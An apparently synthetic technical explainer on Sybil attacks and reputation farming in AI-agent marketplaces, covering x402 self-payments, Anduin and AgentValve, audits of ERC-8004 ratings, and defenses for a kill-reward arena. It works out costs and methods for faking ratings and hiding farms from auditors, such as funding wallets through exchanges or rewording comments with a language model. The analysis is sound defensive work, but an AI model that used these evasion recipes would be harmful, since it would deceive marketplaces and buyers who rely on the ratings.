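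SumUp's designers estimated that, in a voting network of a million users, each connection between an honest user and an attacker would allow 10 to 30 bogus votes under SybilLimit, a detection system, and about one under SumUp, a tolerance system. Detection is easier to add to an existing platform because it needs only a map of who knows whom. Tolerance requires the platform to set how much credit each action uses and to track that credit.

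Tolerance also blocks some honest transactions. A seller whom the buyer can trust for only 3 units can't make a sale that puts 10 at risk, however reliable the seller is. One member's misbehavior can also harm others. If the operator uses up the 2 units available through Ana and never returns them, Ana's credit with the buyer falls from 5 units to 3, leaving less for the honest sellers she trusts.

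Resnick and Sami proved in 2009 that some loss of this kind is unavoidable. Any system of indirect trust that stops operators from increasing their total trust through extra identities will sometimes reduce the community's trust balances, even when the transactions are profitable on average.

### Newcomers whom nobody trusted has rated

An honest newcomer and an unused disposable identity both get zero under all of these scores, because neither is connected to a trusted identity. The buyer therefore has no reason to prefer the newcomer.

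The newcomer can get a score by doing good work for someone the buyer's trust reaches. If Ana hires the newcomer and then trusts them with 2 units, their score for the buyer becomes 2. But Ana has to hire them first, and the buyer's score for them doesn't help her decide whether to. This resembles the dues in Friedman and Resnick's model, except that it matters whom the newcomer works for. Good work for Bea's other customers may not raise the newcomer's score for a buyer whose trust doesn't reach those customers.

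For credit networks, Viswanath and colleagues recommend that someone who requests a new connection extend credit to the person who accepts it but receive none in return. Otherwise, an operator could collect credit just by sending requests. An honest newcomer therefore also starts by extending credit to strangers before receiving any.

Rules that divide a score among disposable identities also divide it among honest newcomers. Under the halving rule, if a member with a score of 5 recommends one newcomer, the newcomer gets 2.5, but if the member recommends ten good newcomers, each gets 0.25. Stannat and colleagues acknowledge that such limits give some honest participants lower scores than they deserve, which gives those participants less reason to contribute.

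A marketplace might instead reserve some jobs for agents without a score and assign those jobs at random. Each unrated identity would have the same chance of getting a job, so the operator could take most of the reserved jobs by registering many identities. If there were ten honest newcomers and the operator registered 990 disposable identities, the honest newcomers would get about 1% of the reserved jobs.

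The marketplace could instead give each applicant a small paid test and have a trusted member check the result. Applicants who pass would get their first rating from that member, whose ratings already count in the calculation. Someone operating a disposable identity could also pass, but only by doing real work, which makes the identity more expensive to create. The marketplace should pay less for the test than the work costs an efficient operator, or the operator could profit from taking tests.

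## Rating agents by the payments they receive

A marketplace could also ignore reviews and rank agents by what customers pay them. Payments look harder to fake because each one costs the buyer money. Payments made through x402, a protocol that lets software pay for a web request as it makes the request, are also easy to count because a public blockchain records them all.

This protection disappears when one operator controls both the buyer and the seller. As in the LooksRare trades, the money stays with the operator, so the main identity can record a sale of any size for only the transaction fee.

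### Self-payment on x402

On x402, someone else may pay even that fee, because a service called a *facilitator* submits each payment to the blockchain and covers the network's charge. Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined 136.7 million x402 payments on the Base blockchain from September 2025 to June 2026 in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*. In 21% of them, a wallet paid itself or the money never left a closed group of wallets. Another 64% stayed within groups that had other links, such as a shared source of funds. The remaining 15% went to someone outside the payer's group.

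One group of 337 wallets sent 31.6 million payments to a single recipient, lnpay, which returned about 98% of the money to the wallet that had funded the group. The remaining $6,917 comes to about two hundredths of a cent per payment.

A company might move money between its own wallets to keep accounts for real customers, so Ling and colleagues do not accuse anyone of deception. But such payments don't show that independent customers chose the service, yet x402scan, a public index, ranks services by their number of completed payments. Ranking by dollars instead would not help, because an operator can send the same money between its wallets repeatedly.

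*Sybil-Resistant Service Discovery for Agent Economies* (Shi and Joo, 2025) proposes weighting each payment by the payer's reputation. In its example, a spam service collects $1 from each of 10,000 new wallets, while a background-check service receives $5,000 from 50 experienced customers. The spam service receives more payments and more money, but its payers have no reputation to give those payments weight. The payers' reputations have to come from outside the payment record, for instance from their trading history.

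Shi and Joo's formula averages over a service's payers, so an operator could use worthless wallets to lower a rival's reputation. If the 50 customers each made one payment of $100, 333 payments of $1 from a new wallet would halve the reputation that the background-check service gets from its payers. They did not test the ranking against attacks.

### How large a fee would have to be

A marketplace can charge a fee on every sale to make fake ones unprofitable. *Avoiding ballot stuffing in eBay-like reputation systems* (Bhattacharjee and Goel, 2005) studies sellers who collude with buyers on fake sales to collect good feedback. It uses a simplified model to derive how high the transaction cost must be, relative to the *reputation premium*, to make these sales unprofitable. The reputation premium is the extra a seller earns from a better reputation.

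The farming calculation gives a simple version of this condition. Suppose one more fake sale lets an agent charge Δ more on each of its next *n* real sales. If the marketplace keeps a fee of *f*, the fake sale loses money when

f > nΔ

If the fake sale lets the agent charge a tenth of a cent more on 1,000 later sales, it is worth $1, so the fee has to exceed $1. Honest agents would pay the same fee on every sale. The median x402 payment is about one cent, so the fee would be a hundred times the price. Traupman (2007) raised this objection to Bhattacharjee and Goel's approach in *Resisting Sybils in Peer-to-peer Markets*, noting that a fee high enough to stop fake feedback might also drive away honest users.

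A percentage fee deters fake sales even less if every sale counts equally toward an agent's rating, because the operator can fake the cheapest sales. With a 15% fee, faking a one-cent sale costs 0.15 cents.

Even a small fee may discourage operators who fake sales by the million. The largest facilitator on Base began charging for each payment on 1 January 2026, and Ling and colleagues found that daily payments then had their largest sustained fall. Some of the biggest groups of wallets were shutting down at around the same time, so the fee may not fully explain the fall.

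### How Anduin connects a buyer to an unfamiliar seller

*Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes ratings that need no extra fee, because faking them requires paying sellers that the operator doesn't own. The graph has buyers on one side and sellers, or *providers*, on the other. A line connects each buyer to every provider they paid in the last 90 days. In the basic version, the line's weight is the amount paid.

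To rate an unfamiliar provider for a particular buyer, Anduin looks for routes with three steps:

1. The buyer has paid a *known provider*.
2. A *co-user*, meaning another buyer, has paid the same known provider.
3. The co-user has also paid the *candidate*, a provider that the first buyer has never used.

The cost of forging a line depends on who owns its two ends:

| Payment the operator wants on record | Cost to the operator |
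|---|---|
| From the operator's wallet to the operator's agent | The transaction fee |
| From the operator's wallet to someone else's agent | The whole payment plus the fee |
| From an honest buyer to any agent | Impossible to forge |

### Six ratings on a small graph

In an example from Ramji and colleagues, a buyer has paid a known provider $4. One co-user, here called Carla, has paid $8 each to the known provider and a candidate. A second co-user, Dev, has paid each of them $1. Suppose an operator wants a new agent with no real customers to rank above this candidate.

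Three simple ratings let the operator do this for little more than the transaction fees:

- *Usage ranking* counts everyone who has paid the candidate, here two buyers. The operator needs three wallets that pay the new agent.
- *Collaborative filtering* counts only co-users, and again there are two. Each of the operator's three wallets also has to make a tiny payment to the known provider.
- *Co-user spending* adds up what co-users have paid the candidate, here $9. One wallet can make a tiny payment to the known provider and then pay the operator's agent $10.

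Anduin's own ratings also limit each co-user's contribution by what that co-user has paid the known providers.

The *maximum flow* rating works like the pipes in the previous section. Carla and Dev could carry $9 to the candidate, but only $4 can leave the buyer, so the candidate scores 4.

The *summation* rating applies the buyer's $4 limit to each co-user separately. Carla contributes 4 and Dev contributes 1, for a score of 5. If a buyer and a co-user share several known providers, Anduin takes the smaller of their two payments to each provider and adds up these amounts. The co-user contributes that total or the amount they paid the candidate, whichever is less.

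The *amplified flow* rating multiplies the buyer's $4 by the number of co-users who have paid both the known provider and the candidate. Two co-users raise the limit to $8. Carla can use all of it, so the candidate scores 8.

At a fee of 1.7 cents per payment, the average that Ramji and colleagues used, the operator would pay about the following:

| Rating | Candidate's score | Wallets the operator needs | Operator's cost |
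|---|---|---|---|
| Usage ranking | 2 | 3 | $0.05 |
| Collaborative filtering | 2 | 3 | $0.10 |
| Co-user spending | 9 | 1 | $0.03 |
| Maximum flow | 4 | 1 | $4.03, for a tie |
| Summation | 5 | 2 | $5.07 |
| Amplified flow | 8 | 3 | $8.10 |

Ramji and colleagues proved that an operator who pays a total of *m* to known providers cannot raise the new agent's score above *m* under any of Anduin's three ratings. Every route to the agent passes through one of the operator's wallets, and together those wallets can carry no more than they paid the known providers. Adding wallets therefore doesn't help unless the operator spends more.

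The buyer's own spending with known providers also limits maximum flow. In the example, an operator with a million dollars could still only tie at 4. But honest candidates often tie at the limit too, which makes the rating less useful.

### The test on 66 million payments

Ramji and colleagues collected 66 million x402 payments, worth $6.1 million, made over 157 days between March and August 2026. They removed payments from a wallet to itself and calculated ratings from the payments made in the 90 days before 21 June.

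Of the 136,646 buyers in those 90 days, only 813 went on to pay an established provider that was new to them within the next month. The test checked whether each rating had put that provider first on the buyer's list, which had 381 candidates on average. Ramji and colleagues then simulated an operator who adds one new provider and any number of wallets, and calculated the cheapest way to reach the top of all 813 lists. The table compares that cost with the $41,331 that the 813 buyers had spent:

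| Rating | Chosen provider ranked first | Cost of first place | Share of buyers' spending | Cost of a top-ten place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usage ranking | 3.7% | $217,539 | 526% | $848 |
| Collaborative filtering | 23.2% | $358 | 0.9% | $100 |
| Maximum flow | 4.8% | $4,673 | 11.3% | $1,701 |
| Summation | 20.0% | $4,330 | 10.5% | $961 |
| Amplified flow | 22.8% | $8,259 | 20.0% | $1,145 |

Amplified flow was about as accurate as collaborative filtering and cost 23 times as much to manipulate. Co-user spending was less accurate, at 12.1%, and almost free to manipulate.

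The price for usage ranking looks wrong. It covers 12.8 million fees, but the paper defines this rating as the number of distinct buyers, and outnumbering all 136,646 of them would cost about $2,300. The simulation may have counted payments instead.

Amplified flow's best published accuracy in the main comparison was 23.6%, reached when Anduin weighted each line by the logarithm of the amount paid. The 20% attack cost comes from a version that used dollars plus fees, so the two figures describe different ratings. Logarithms make large honest payments cheaper to match. Suppose a buyer and a co-user have each paid a known provider $100, and the co-user has paid a candidate $100. If lines are weighted in dollars, an operator would have to spend about $100 to match that candidate. With natural logarithms, the candidate scores about 4.6, and the operator can beat it for about $6, including fees,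 by having 21 wallets each pay the known provider 25 cents.

An operator may also aim for something cheaper than first place on every list. Under amplified flow, a top-ten place costs 2.8% of the buyers' spending. The largest buyer accounted for $12,612, or 31% of the total, and first place on that buyer's list costs $291.

The simulation used a fixed record, so it can't show how real operators would respond to the ratings or how buyers would behave once they relied on them. Predicting a purchase also doesn't necessarily identify good work, because the payment stays on record even if the buyer regrets it.

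Some of the purchases may be fake. Removing payments from a wallet to itself does not remove payments between different wallets of one operator, which made up much of the traffic that Ling and colleagues studied. If such a wallet was among the 813 buyers, predicting its next fake purchase would count as a success. About four-fifths of the payments in Ling and colleagues' study date from 2025, so the share of payments between one operator's wallets may be different in Anduin's data.

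Ramji and colleagues did the work at Circle, which issues USDC, the stablecoin most used on x402. Circle could benefit if agents had to pay in stablecoins to build a reputation. The payments are public, so other researchers can repeat the test.

### When the operator doesn't lose the money

Anduin's spending limit counts every payment to someone else's agent as a loss, even though the operator receives a service in return. In the small graph, an operator who already needed $8 of work from the known provider could buy it through three wallets, and the attack would cost only the fees.

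The operator can reuse the three wallets' payments to the known provider to raise the scores of several agents, because Anduin rates each candidate separately. For another three fees, or about five cents, the wallets can pay the operator's second agent and give it the same score as the first. The simulation added only one provider at a time, so it doesn't measure the cost of filling a buyer's top ten.

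An operator gets another discount when a facilitator covers the fees. The version of Anduin in the attack test adds 1.7 cents to the weight of every payment, on the assumption that the payer paid that much in fees. If a facilitator paid them instead, a payment of a tenth of a cent would add 1.8 cents of weight, 18 times what the operator spent. A designer can avoid this by counting only the amount that the provider received.

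### A main identity with real customers

The proof of the spending limit assumes that no honest co-user has paid the operator's agent. But a main identity often has some real customers, and amplified flow then allows a much cheaper attack.

Suppose the buyer has paid a known provider $4, and one honest co-user has paid $100 to that provider and $100 to the main identity. The main identity scores 4, because only $4 can leave the buyer. The operator now adds 24 wallets that each pay one cent to the known provider and one cent to the main identity. This raises the number of shared customers from 1 to 25 and the buyer's limit from $4 to $100. The main identity's score rises to 100, at a cost of about $1.06.

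The summation rating would rise only from 4 to 4.24, because new wallets don't increase what an existing customer can contribute to it. The simulation could not show this difference because its operator always started with a provider that had no customers.

### A known provider that belongs to the operator

Anduin also assumes that the operator owns none of the buyer's known providers. If the operator owned the known provider in the small graph, it would get the $8 back, and the attack on amplified flow would cost about ten cents in fees.

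Summation and amplified flow would then have no useful limit. The operator could use 100 wallets, each paying $4 to the known provider and $4 to the new agent, to reach a score of 400 for $3.40 in fees, reusing the same few dollars. Only maximum flow, the least accurate of Anduin's ratings, would still have a firm limit. Its score couldn't exceed 4, because the operator can't change what the buyer paid.

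An operator can become a known provider by selling the buyer one thing that works. Under the summation rating, each extra wallet then costs two fees, or 3.4 cents in total, and can raise the rating by as much as the buyer paid the operator's provider. This is cheaper than paying an honest provider once the buyer has spent more than 3.4 cents with the operator's provider. An independent provider could sell the same advantage by refunding most of what the operator's wallets pay it.

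### Limiting the payment instead of scoring the seller

*AgentValve* limits how much a buyer may pay a stranger. Like Bazaar in the previous section, it allows a payment only if paths of unused trust from the buyer to the seller can carry the whole sum:

1. The buyer, or a separate path-finding service, looks for suitable paths.
2. A program on the blockchain checks the paths, pays the seller and reserves the trust along them, so that no other payment can use it.
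3. If the buyer reports good work, the program frees the reserved trust and adds the amount of the payment to the buyer's direct trust in the seller. A neutral report, or none before the deadline, only frees the trust. A bad report removes it permanently.

Suppose two honest agents each trust an operator's main identity with $10. As in other credit networks, all of the operator's identities share that $20, so honest buyers can have at most $20 at risk at any moment. In tests with up to 10,000 fake identities, the amount at risk stayed at the limit. Under two rules based on global scores, the amount at risk grew in proportion to the number of identities.

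A new seller can buy its first trust from a *TrustRoot*, one of a few agents the protocol assumes are honest, for a nonrefundable fee equal to the amount of trust. An operator who pays $5 to enter and then cheats a buyer out of $5 only breaks even. But if the operator first does an honest $5 job, the customer's good report adds another $5 of trust without a second fee.

The limit therefore caps the amount at risk at any one time, not total losses over time. Suppose a seller with a $5 limit does faulty work that buyers notice only after a one-week deadline. The program frees the trust each time the deadline passes, so the seller could take $5 a week, or $260 a year, without ever exceeding the limit.

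The protocol also blocks many payments. Its designers built a trust network of 1,055 agents from Ethereum transactions made between January and August 2026, and tried 100 payments of up to about $12. In 44 cases, the network had too little trust between the two agents to carry the payment by any route. Even with up to eight paths of ten steps each, only 50 payments went through. All 100 succeeded in a larger artificial network where every agent trusted six others, but real markets may not become that well connected.

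Admitting a payment over a single direct link costs about 4 to 21 cents on Ethereum, which is 4 to 21 times the median x402 payment. The buyer's report costs extra. AgentValve is therefore better suited to larger purchases, unless it runs on a cheaper blockchain.

Dishonest buyers can also destroy trust between honest agents by filing false bad reports. To do this, an operator first has to earn trust by paying honest agents for work. With paths of up to ten steps, an operator can destroy at most $9 of trust between honest agents for each dollar it pays them. If an honest seller later refunds the dollar, the operator keeps the trust that the payment created, so the damage may cost less than this limit implies. An operator can also keep honest buyers from using the reserved trust by leaving payments unreported until the deadline and then repeating them.

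## Checking a live system for farmed reputation

A marketplace that already shows ratings needs to find out how many of them came from the agents' own operators. ERC-8004 is a good place to learn how, because anyone can read its ratings and the transfers that funded the raters' wallets. Xiong and colleagues collected every registration and rating on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain (BSC) and Base from the launch in early 2026 until 13 May. By then the three had 173,473 registered agents and 155,300 ratings. The market has grown since, and *AgentValve* puts the number of agent identities on blockchains at more than 550,000 by October.

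### What the registries check

ERC-8004's identity registry gives each agent a transferable token that points to a file describing the agent. Its validation registry is meant for independent checks of an agent's work, but Xiong and colleagues found no working copy of it on the three main networks.

A registered identity often has no working agent behind it. Only 3% of identities on Ethereum, 4% on BSC and 15% on Base had a valid description file that listed a service.

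An owner can get round the reputation registry's only rule against self-rating by using a fresh wallet. In a tutorial, Quicknode (2026), which runs an ERC-8004 explorer, lists the rejection of an owner's rating among common errors and advises readers to "Connect a different wallet."

In an earlier draft of the standard, published by Ethereum, an agent had to authorise each reviewer in advance. Reviewers no longer need this permission. According to the draft, requiring it would only partly reduce spam. An operator could authorise their own wallets or refuse to authorise an unhappy customer.

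### Four conditions for a trustworthy score

Xiong and colleagues set four conditions that an average rating must meet before anyone can rely on it:

- The ratings measure the same thing on the same scale.
- A few dishonest ratings cannot move the average as far as their author likes.
- Each rating reflects a real interaction.
- Manipulating the score costs more than the manipulation can bring in.

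They found that the registry met none of them.

The scales differ because reviewers can enter almost any number as a rating and make up their own tag for it. On Base, 764 values were above 100, and 730 of those were revenue figures. All 2,946 ratings tagged "trade" were zero, apparently answering a yes-or-no question. An agent with one rating of 100 and one such zero would average 50. Ratings with the same tag can also use different scales. Among 19 Ethereum ratings tagged "review", the median was 4 but a quarter were 86 or higher, so some reviewers were probably scoring out of 5 and others out of 100. An auditor should therefore average each tag separately and skip any tag whose values don't share a scale.

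### How many ratings it takes to move an average

Suppose an agent has *n* ratings with an average of *m*, so they add up to *nm*. One more rating of *x* changes the average to (nm + x)/(n + 1). To bring the average to a target *τ*, an operator needs

x = (n + 1)τ − nm

The most-rated agent in the study had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9. A single rating of about −155,000 would bring that average to zero, and the registry would accept it. Quicknode's explorer prevents this by excluding ratings below 0 or above 100.

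With a top rating of *v*, the operator needs several ratings instead of one extreme value. After *k* top ratings the average is (nm + kv)/(n + k). Setting this to at least *τ* and solving for *k* gives the formula used earlier:

k ≥ n(τ − m)/(v − τ)

The table applies it to an agent with 20 ratings that average 70 out of 100, using the median fee per rating on each blockchain:

| Target average | Ratings of 100 needed | Cost on Base | Cost on BSC | Cost on Ethereum |
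|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 10 | $0.03 | $0.04 | $0.55 |
| 90 | 40 | $0.11 | $0.17 | $2.20 |
| 95 | 100 | $0.27 | $0.42 | $5.50 |
| 99 | 580 | $1.57 | $2.44 | $31.90 |

Most agents have far fewer than 20 ratings. Rated agents had an average of 2.0 ratings on Ethereum, 4.3 on Base and 6.8 on BSC. The median agent needed only one top rating to reach 90, so the median cost was a single fee of $0.055 on Ethereum, $0.0042 on BSC and $0.0027 on Base.

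Damaging a rival is cheaper still. If a rival has 20 ratings that average 95, two ratings of zero pull it below 90.

Xiong and colleagues recommend replacing the average with a median or a trimmed mean, which leaves out the most extreme values. A median stops one huge value from deciding the score, but it fails once most ratings are farmed. If all 20 honest ratings in the example are below 90, it takes 21 top ratings to raise the median to 100, about half as many as were needed with the average. A marketplace also has to count each reviewer only once, since one reviewer on Base rated the same agent 1,181 times.

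### Ratings without a purchase

On Ethereum, 98.7% of ratings had neither proof of payment nor a reference to the task, compared with 99.3% on Base and 100% on BSC. Xiong and colleagues therefore checked whether Base reviewers had ever sent the kind of transfer that x402 uses. Only 6.2% had, and those reviewers wrote 5.1% of the ratings. Some of the others may have used a free service or paid from another wallet, so the check doesn't prove their ratings are false.

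A claimed proof of payment is weak evidence unless someone verifies it. On Base, the test for shared funding described below flagged 92.6% of the ratings that claimed such proof, the same share as among ratings with no evidence. An auditor has to confirm that the reviewer paid the agent before rating it. This is often difficult. Of 669 Base ratings with an x402 payment number, 668 led to one escrow account shared by many agents, and the transfer into it did not identify the job.

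For the fourth condition, the earlier comparison used the median income of paid agents on Base, which was $0.70, or 259 times the fee for one rating. The mean was $16.74 because a minority of agents earned much more.

### Tracing who first funded each reviewer

A new wallet normally needs a little of the blockchain's currency to pay its first fee, and the transfer that supplies it stays on record. Xiong and colleagues used these transfers to group reviewers:

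1. For each reviewer, find the address that first sent it currency.
2. Follow that address back to its own first funder, and so on. If A funded B and B funded C, then B and C belong to the same group.
3. Merge groups across blockchains when the same address funded reviewers on more than one.
4. Leave out funders that are smart contracts, meaning programs on the blockchain.

They call the resulting groups candidate campaigns and flag the reviewers in them. They then removed all flagged ratings to see what was left:

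| Blockchain | Reviewers flagged | Ratings flagged | Rated agents affected | Rated agents left with no ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethereum | 73.5% | 41.4% | 26.4% | 15.8% |
| BSC | 59.2% | 96.3% | 81.4% | 77.9% |
| Base | 90.6% | 92.6% | 96.2% | 86.8% |

The BSC percentages come from only 76 reviewers, of whom 45 were flagged.

Leaving out smart contracts avoids some false alarms, but it also misses farms that fund their wallets through one, as the most blatant group on Base did. Xiong and colleagues found that group separately, by looking up who had triggered the funding transactions. One operator had funded 80 wallets, and each gave ten agents a rating of 100. After that, 79 of the wallets never sent another transaction. At the median fee, the 800 ratings would have cost about $2.16.

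Applications can also pay their users' fees. A reviewer's wallet may then need no funding, which leaves nothing to trace.

### How many honest reviewers share a funder

Two strangers who buy currency on the same exchange and withdraw it to new wallets may end up in one group because the exchange was the first funder of both. Excluding smart contracts doesn't remove exchanges, since they often pay out from ordinary wallets. Xiong and colleagues describe no separate exclusion for exchanges. Employees whose company set up their wallets would also be grouped together.

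The study gives no estimate of how often this happens to honest reviewers. If it happens to a share *h* of them, and the trace catches every farmed reviewer, then a flagged share *F* implies a farmed share of

(F − h)/(1 − h)

The result depends heavily on *h*:

| Blockchain | Farmed share if no honest reviewers share a funder | If 20% do | If 50% do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethereum | 73.5% | 67% | 47% |
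| BSC | 59.2% | 49% | 18% |
| Base | 90.6% | 88% | 81% |

An auditor can estimate *h* by tracing wallets that have never rated an agent but are on the same blockchain as the reviewers' wallets and of similar age. This comparison group should be the same size as the reviewer group, because a larger group contains more chance matches.

*Most ERC-8004 reputation is manufactured* (2026), a report by TrustAgent, a company that sells agent scores, proposes giving each funder one vote, however many wallets it has funded. Two hundred wallets with one funder would then count once. But honest customers who funded their wallets from the same exchange would also share one vote. If the marketplace exempts exchanges to avoid this, operators can fund their wallets through an exchange.

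Tracing reviewers also reduces their privacy. *Anonymous Credentials for Trustless Agents (ACTA)* points out that filtering by reviewer requires reviewers to be identifiable, and that anyone can link a client's interactions and infer, for example, its trading patterns.

### Comparing the study with other counts

In *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, a post on Ethereum's research forum, OB-David independently analysed the Ethereum blockchain up to 9 June 2026. About 95% of agents had no reviewer, which agrees with Xiong and colleagues' numbers. Of the agents that had reviewers, 89% had exactly one, so removing a single reviewer often leaves a rated agent on Ethereum with no ratings.

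OB-David found a sparse network with little clustering, in which agents rarely rated each other. That doesn't rule out farming, because a hundred disposable wallets that all rate one agent need not be linked to each other. OB-David did not trace funding, so the post neither supports nor contradicts the flagged shares. In the replies, one reader suggested that much of the trust between agents might form outside the blockchain. OB-David agreed that high fees on Ethereum probably keep many interactions out of the record.

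TrustAgent counted 374,082 ratings on Base by 28 July. Three quarters of them were for one agent and came from just 62 addresses, an average of about 4,530 ratings each. It also found that 89.6% of reviewers had rated only one agent, and took this as a sign of disposable wallets. But this count can't distinguish a disposable wallet from a satisfied customer who uses only one service. Another agent had 7,420 reviewers, who could account for up to three quarters of those who rated only one agent.

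TrustAgent applied its own filter to 150 randomly chosen agents and flagged only 8.8% of their ratings, compared with 92.6% in Xiong and colleagues' study. TrustAgent attributes the gap to a few heavily rated agents that dominate any count of ratings. This can't fully explain it, because 86.8% of rated agents in Xiong and colleagues' study lost every rating, and that figure counts each agent equally. The most-rated agent in May also had only 1,552 ratings. A difference between the filters is a more likely cause. For example, if TrustAgent compared only the reviewers of the same agent with each other, it would miss a group that leaves one rating on each of thousands of agents.

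The totals conflict as well. Registry records are permanent, so the number of rated agents should not fall, yet Xiong and colleagues found 28,592 in May and TrustAgent found 27,615 in July. Excluding the one huge agent, TrustAgent counted at least 28,000 fewer ratings than Xiong and colleagues. Either at least one dataset is incomplete or the two use different definitions, so an auditor should reconcile the totals before comparing percentages.

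### Whether the flagged groups made money

The study shows coordination but doesn't measure profit. It doesn't establish that the people who funded the reviewers also owned the rated agents, or that the ratings brought in customers.

The Ethereum results look most like farming for sales. Agents with a valid file and a listed service could gain the most from a good score, and 81% of them had flagged ratings, compared with 26.4% of all rated agents. Removing the flagged ratings lowered these agents' scores by a median of 15.9 points where other ratings remained.

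The other two blockchains fit this explanation less well. On Base, 98.5% of rated agents with no description file had flagged ratings, even though customers could not have found a service through such entries. Removing flagged ratings changed the median score there by only 0.2 points. On BSC, removing them raised the median score by 9.1 points. One group of 20 BSC wallets wrote about three quarters of all ratings on that blockchain, and 73% of the group's ratings were exactly 70, which is too low to help an agent score above 90.

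These groups may have been automated testing services, or people hoping that a future airdrop would reward activity. Ratings on different scales may also have distorted the changes in score. To show profit, an auditor has to connect the reviewers to the agent's owner, then compare the agent's income from unrelated customers before and after the ratings. Similar agents that received no such ratings would show how much of the change might have happened anyway.

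### Signs of farming in kill records

An auditor can adapt the same methods to defeats. Each of the following signs has innocent explanations, so the auditor should compare a suspected killer with other players of similar rank:

- **Victims that never win.** A beginner who wins 30% of matches has about a 3% chance of losing the first ten. If most of a killer's victims have ten losses and no wins, bad luck is an unlikely explanation.
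- **Single-use accounts.** The victim registers, loses and disappears. Many honest beginners also quit after an early defeat, so the auditor needs to know how often other players' victims do so.
- **Shared funding.** The same wallet or payment card paid for several victims. If the arena refunds part of a stake, the auditor can also check whether the refunds end up in one place.
- **Repeated pairings.** Xiong and colleagues measure these as one minus the number of distinct pairs divided by the number of events. A killer with 60 kills of the same six victims scores 0.9. Friends who practise together can also score high, as can anyone in a small arena.
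- **Copied behaviour.** Victims make the same moves or die after the same number of seconds. In ratings, the equivalent is a repeated score or comment. In Quicknode's *Feedback #1* (2026), a reviewer on Base gives an agent 100 with a general remark about audited implementations of ERC-8004. A day later, a different agent on Ethereum received the same score and remark, as Quicknode also shows. This suggests a template but doesn't prove that one operator wrote both.

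To check for copied behaviour, Xiong and colleagues calculate an *effective number* of scores or tags. If a group gives two scores equally often, the number is 2. If it gives one of them 90% of the time, the number falls to about 1.4. Nine Ethereum wallets with the same funder had an effective number of 1.7. They wrote 90 ratings of only three agents, with a repeated-pairing score of 0.7. An auditor can apply the same calculation to match lengths or the ways victims die.

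### What it costs to avoid these signs

In the example arena, a victim costs five cents, dies once and brings the main identity 30 cents. The operator can give that victim a win by first having it kill another disposable identity. The extra identity costs five cents but raises the victim's points from 100 to 115, so killing the victim pays 33 cents. The profit per kill falls only from 25 cents to 23. The auditor can respond by ignoring wins against other suspect accounts, which forces the operator to beat strangers or pay them to lose.

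A farmer can even make more profit by avoiding repeated pairings. If the arena allows repeated kills, killing one victim ten times makes a profit of $2.25, while killing ten victims once each makes $2.50. But if an identity costs $1, killing one victim ten times makes $1.30, while killing ten victims once each loses $7. Repeated pairings are therefore a useful sign of farming mainly where identities are expensive.

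To avoid single-use accounts, the operator has to keep each victim active before and after its defeat. If 100 extra matches cost ten cents in computing, the profit falls to 15 cents. In a rating system, the operator might have each wallet rate many agents, for one small fee per rating. But wallets that all rate the same long list of agents are easy to notice.

To hide a common funder, an attacker has to fund each account separately, for instance through individual withdrawals from an exchange. If each withdrawal costs 20 cents, the cost of a victim rises to 25 cents and the profit falls to five. The exchange may know that one customer made all the withdrawals, but an outside auditor usually can't see its records. Varying the victims' behaviour costs much less, since a script can choose random moves and a language model can reword comments.

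An operator who has to avoid several signs at once pays much more. Giving a victim a win takes two accounts, the victim and one that loses to it, and if both need separate funding they cost 50 cents together. The kill pays 33 cents, so the operator loses 17 cents before paying for any extra matches. Where accounts can lose more than once, the operator could save money by having one account lose to many victims, but those losses would link the victims.

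## Choosing a set of defenses and testing it

An operator can avoid most signs of farming for a few cents per victim, so a generous reward needs both detection and rules that make it hard to farm. In the example arena, a new agent costs five cents and killing it once earns the main identity 30 cents.

### Adding defenses to the arena one at a time

**Starting new accounts at zero points** cuts the operator's profit from 25 cents to 5 cents. Honest newcomers lose 100 free points, worth $2 at the arena's price.

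A high starting score also helps operators who cheat customers. *Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) simulated a used-car market where one operator ran several sellers that advertised poor cars as good ones. When a seller's share of positive votes fell below 30%, the operator replaced it with a new one that started at 80%. When it ran nine of the twelve sellers, the operator took 10–17% of revenue from buyers run by leading language models. The simulation did not vary the starting score, so it doesn't show how much a lower one would help.

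**Without a flat bonus**, the operator loses five cents on each blank victim. Agents can still win points from older agents, but no new points enter the arena.

If the arena burns ten cents of the loser's stake, the operator loses 15 cents per victim. A beginner who loses 14 of their first 20 matches loses $1.40 to this burn.

With a waiting period, the arena ignores matches that involve agents less than 90 days old. The operator still loses 15 cents per victim, because waiting costs nothing. *Deliberative Curation* describes its own waiting period as a weak barrier against patient attackers. Honest newcomers earn nothing for three months, but defeats during that time no longer burn any of their stake.

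**Rewards weighted by reputation.** The arena now restores a bonus of up to 30 cents, in proportion to the victim's reputation in the marketplace. Killing a victim with no reputation still earns no bonus, but the operator can buy the victim a reputation first. If the arena uses average ratings from a registry like ERC-8004, a single top rating gives a new agent a perfect score for about a quarter of a cent. Killing that agent then earns the operator 30 cents, and the agent costs about 15 cents, so farming is profitable again.

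The arena can fix this by destroying as much of the loser's stake as it pays the winner:

| Rules, added in order | Operator's best result per victim | What an honest newcomer pays |
|---|---|---|
| Original arena | $0.25 | $0.05 to register |
| Zero starting points | $0.05 | Gives up 100 free points, worth $2 |
| No flat bonus | −$0.05 | Loses the $0.10 bonus for each win |
| $0.10 of stake burned per defeat | −$0.15 | $1.40 for 14 early defeats |
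| 90-day wait | −$0.15 | Three months without rewards, but defeats are free |
| Reward of up to $0.30, weighted by the victim's reputation | $0.15 | Wins over agents without a reputation still pay nothing |
| Burned stake equal to the reward | −$0.05 | Nothing for a defeat at first, then up to $0.30 as reputation grows |

The last version stays unprofitable however often a victim dies, but honest players as a group gain nothing from the rewards.

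### How weighted rewards spread farming to the marketplace

Before the arena used marketplace ratings, an operator had no reason to buy them for a victim. Now each farmed victim also looks like a well-reviewed service provider, and the operator can use it to attract real customers.

A reputation that is harder to fake helps, but the operator can spread its cost over many defeats. With ten cents burned per defeat, each death of a fully rated victim leaves the operator 20 cents. If the victim can die *n* times, building its reputation is worthwhile as long as that costs less than

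20*n* − 5 cents

The limit is 15 cents for one death and $9.95 for 50 deaths. An operator with that much to spend on each victim might be able to afford even the payment-based ratings that Ramji and colleagues designed.

Weighted rewards also turn honest agents with good reputations into targets. Such an agent is worth 30 cents to anyone who can beat it, even if it is good at its job and poor at fighting. If it loses five matches a day under the final rules, it pays $1.50 a day. Its owner might keep it out of the arena or register a blank agent to fight in its place.

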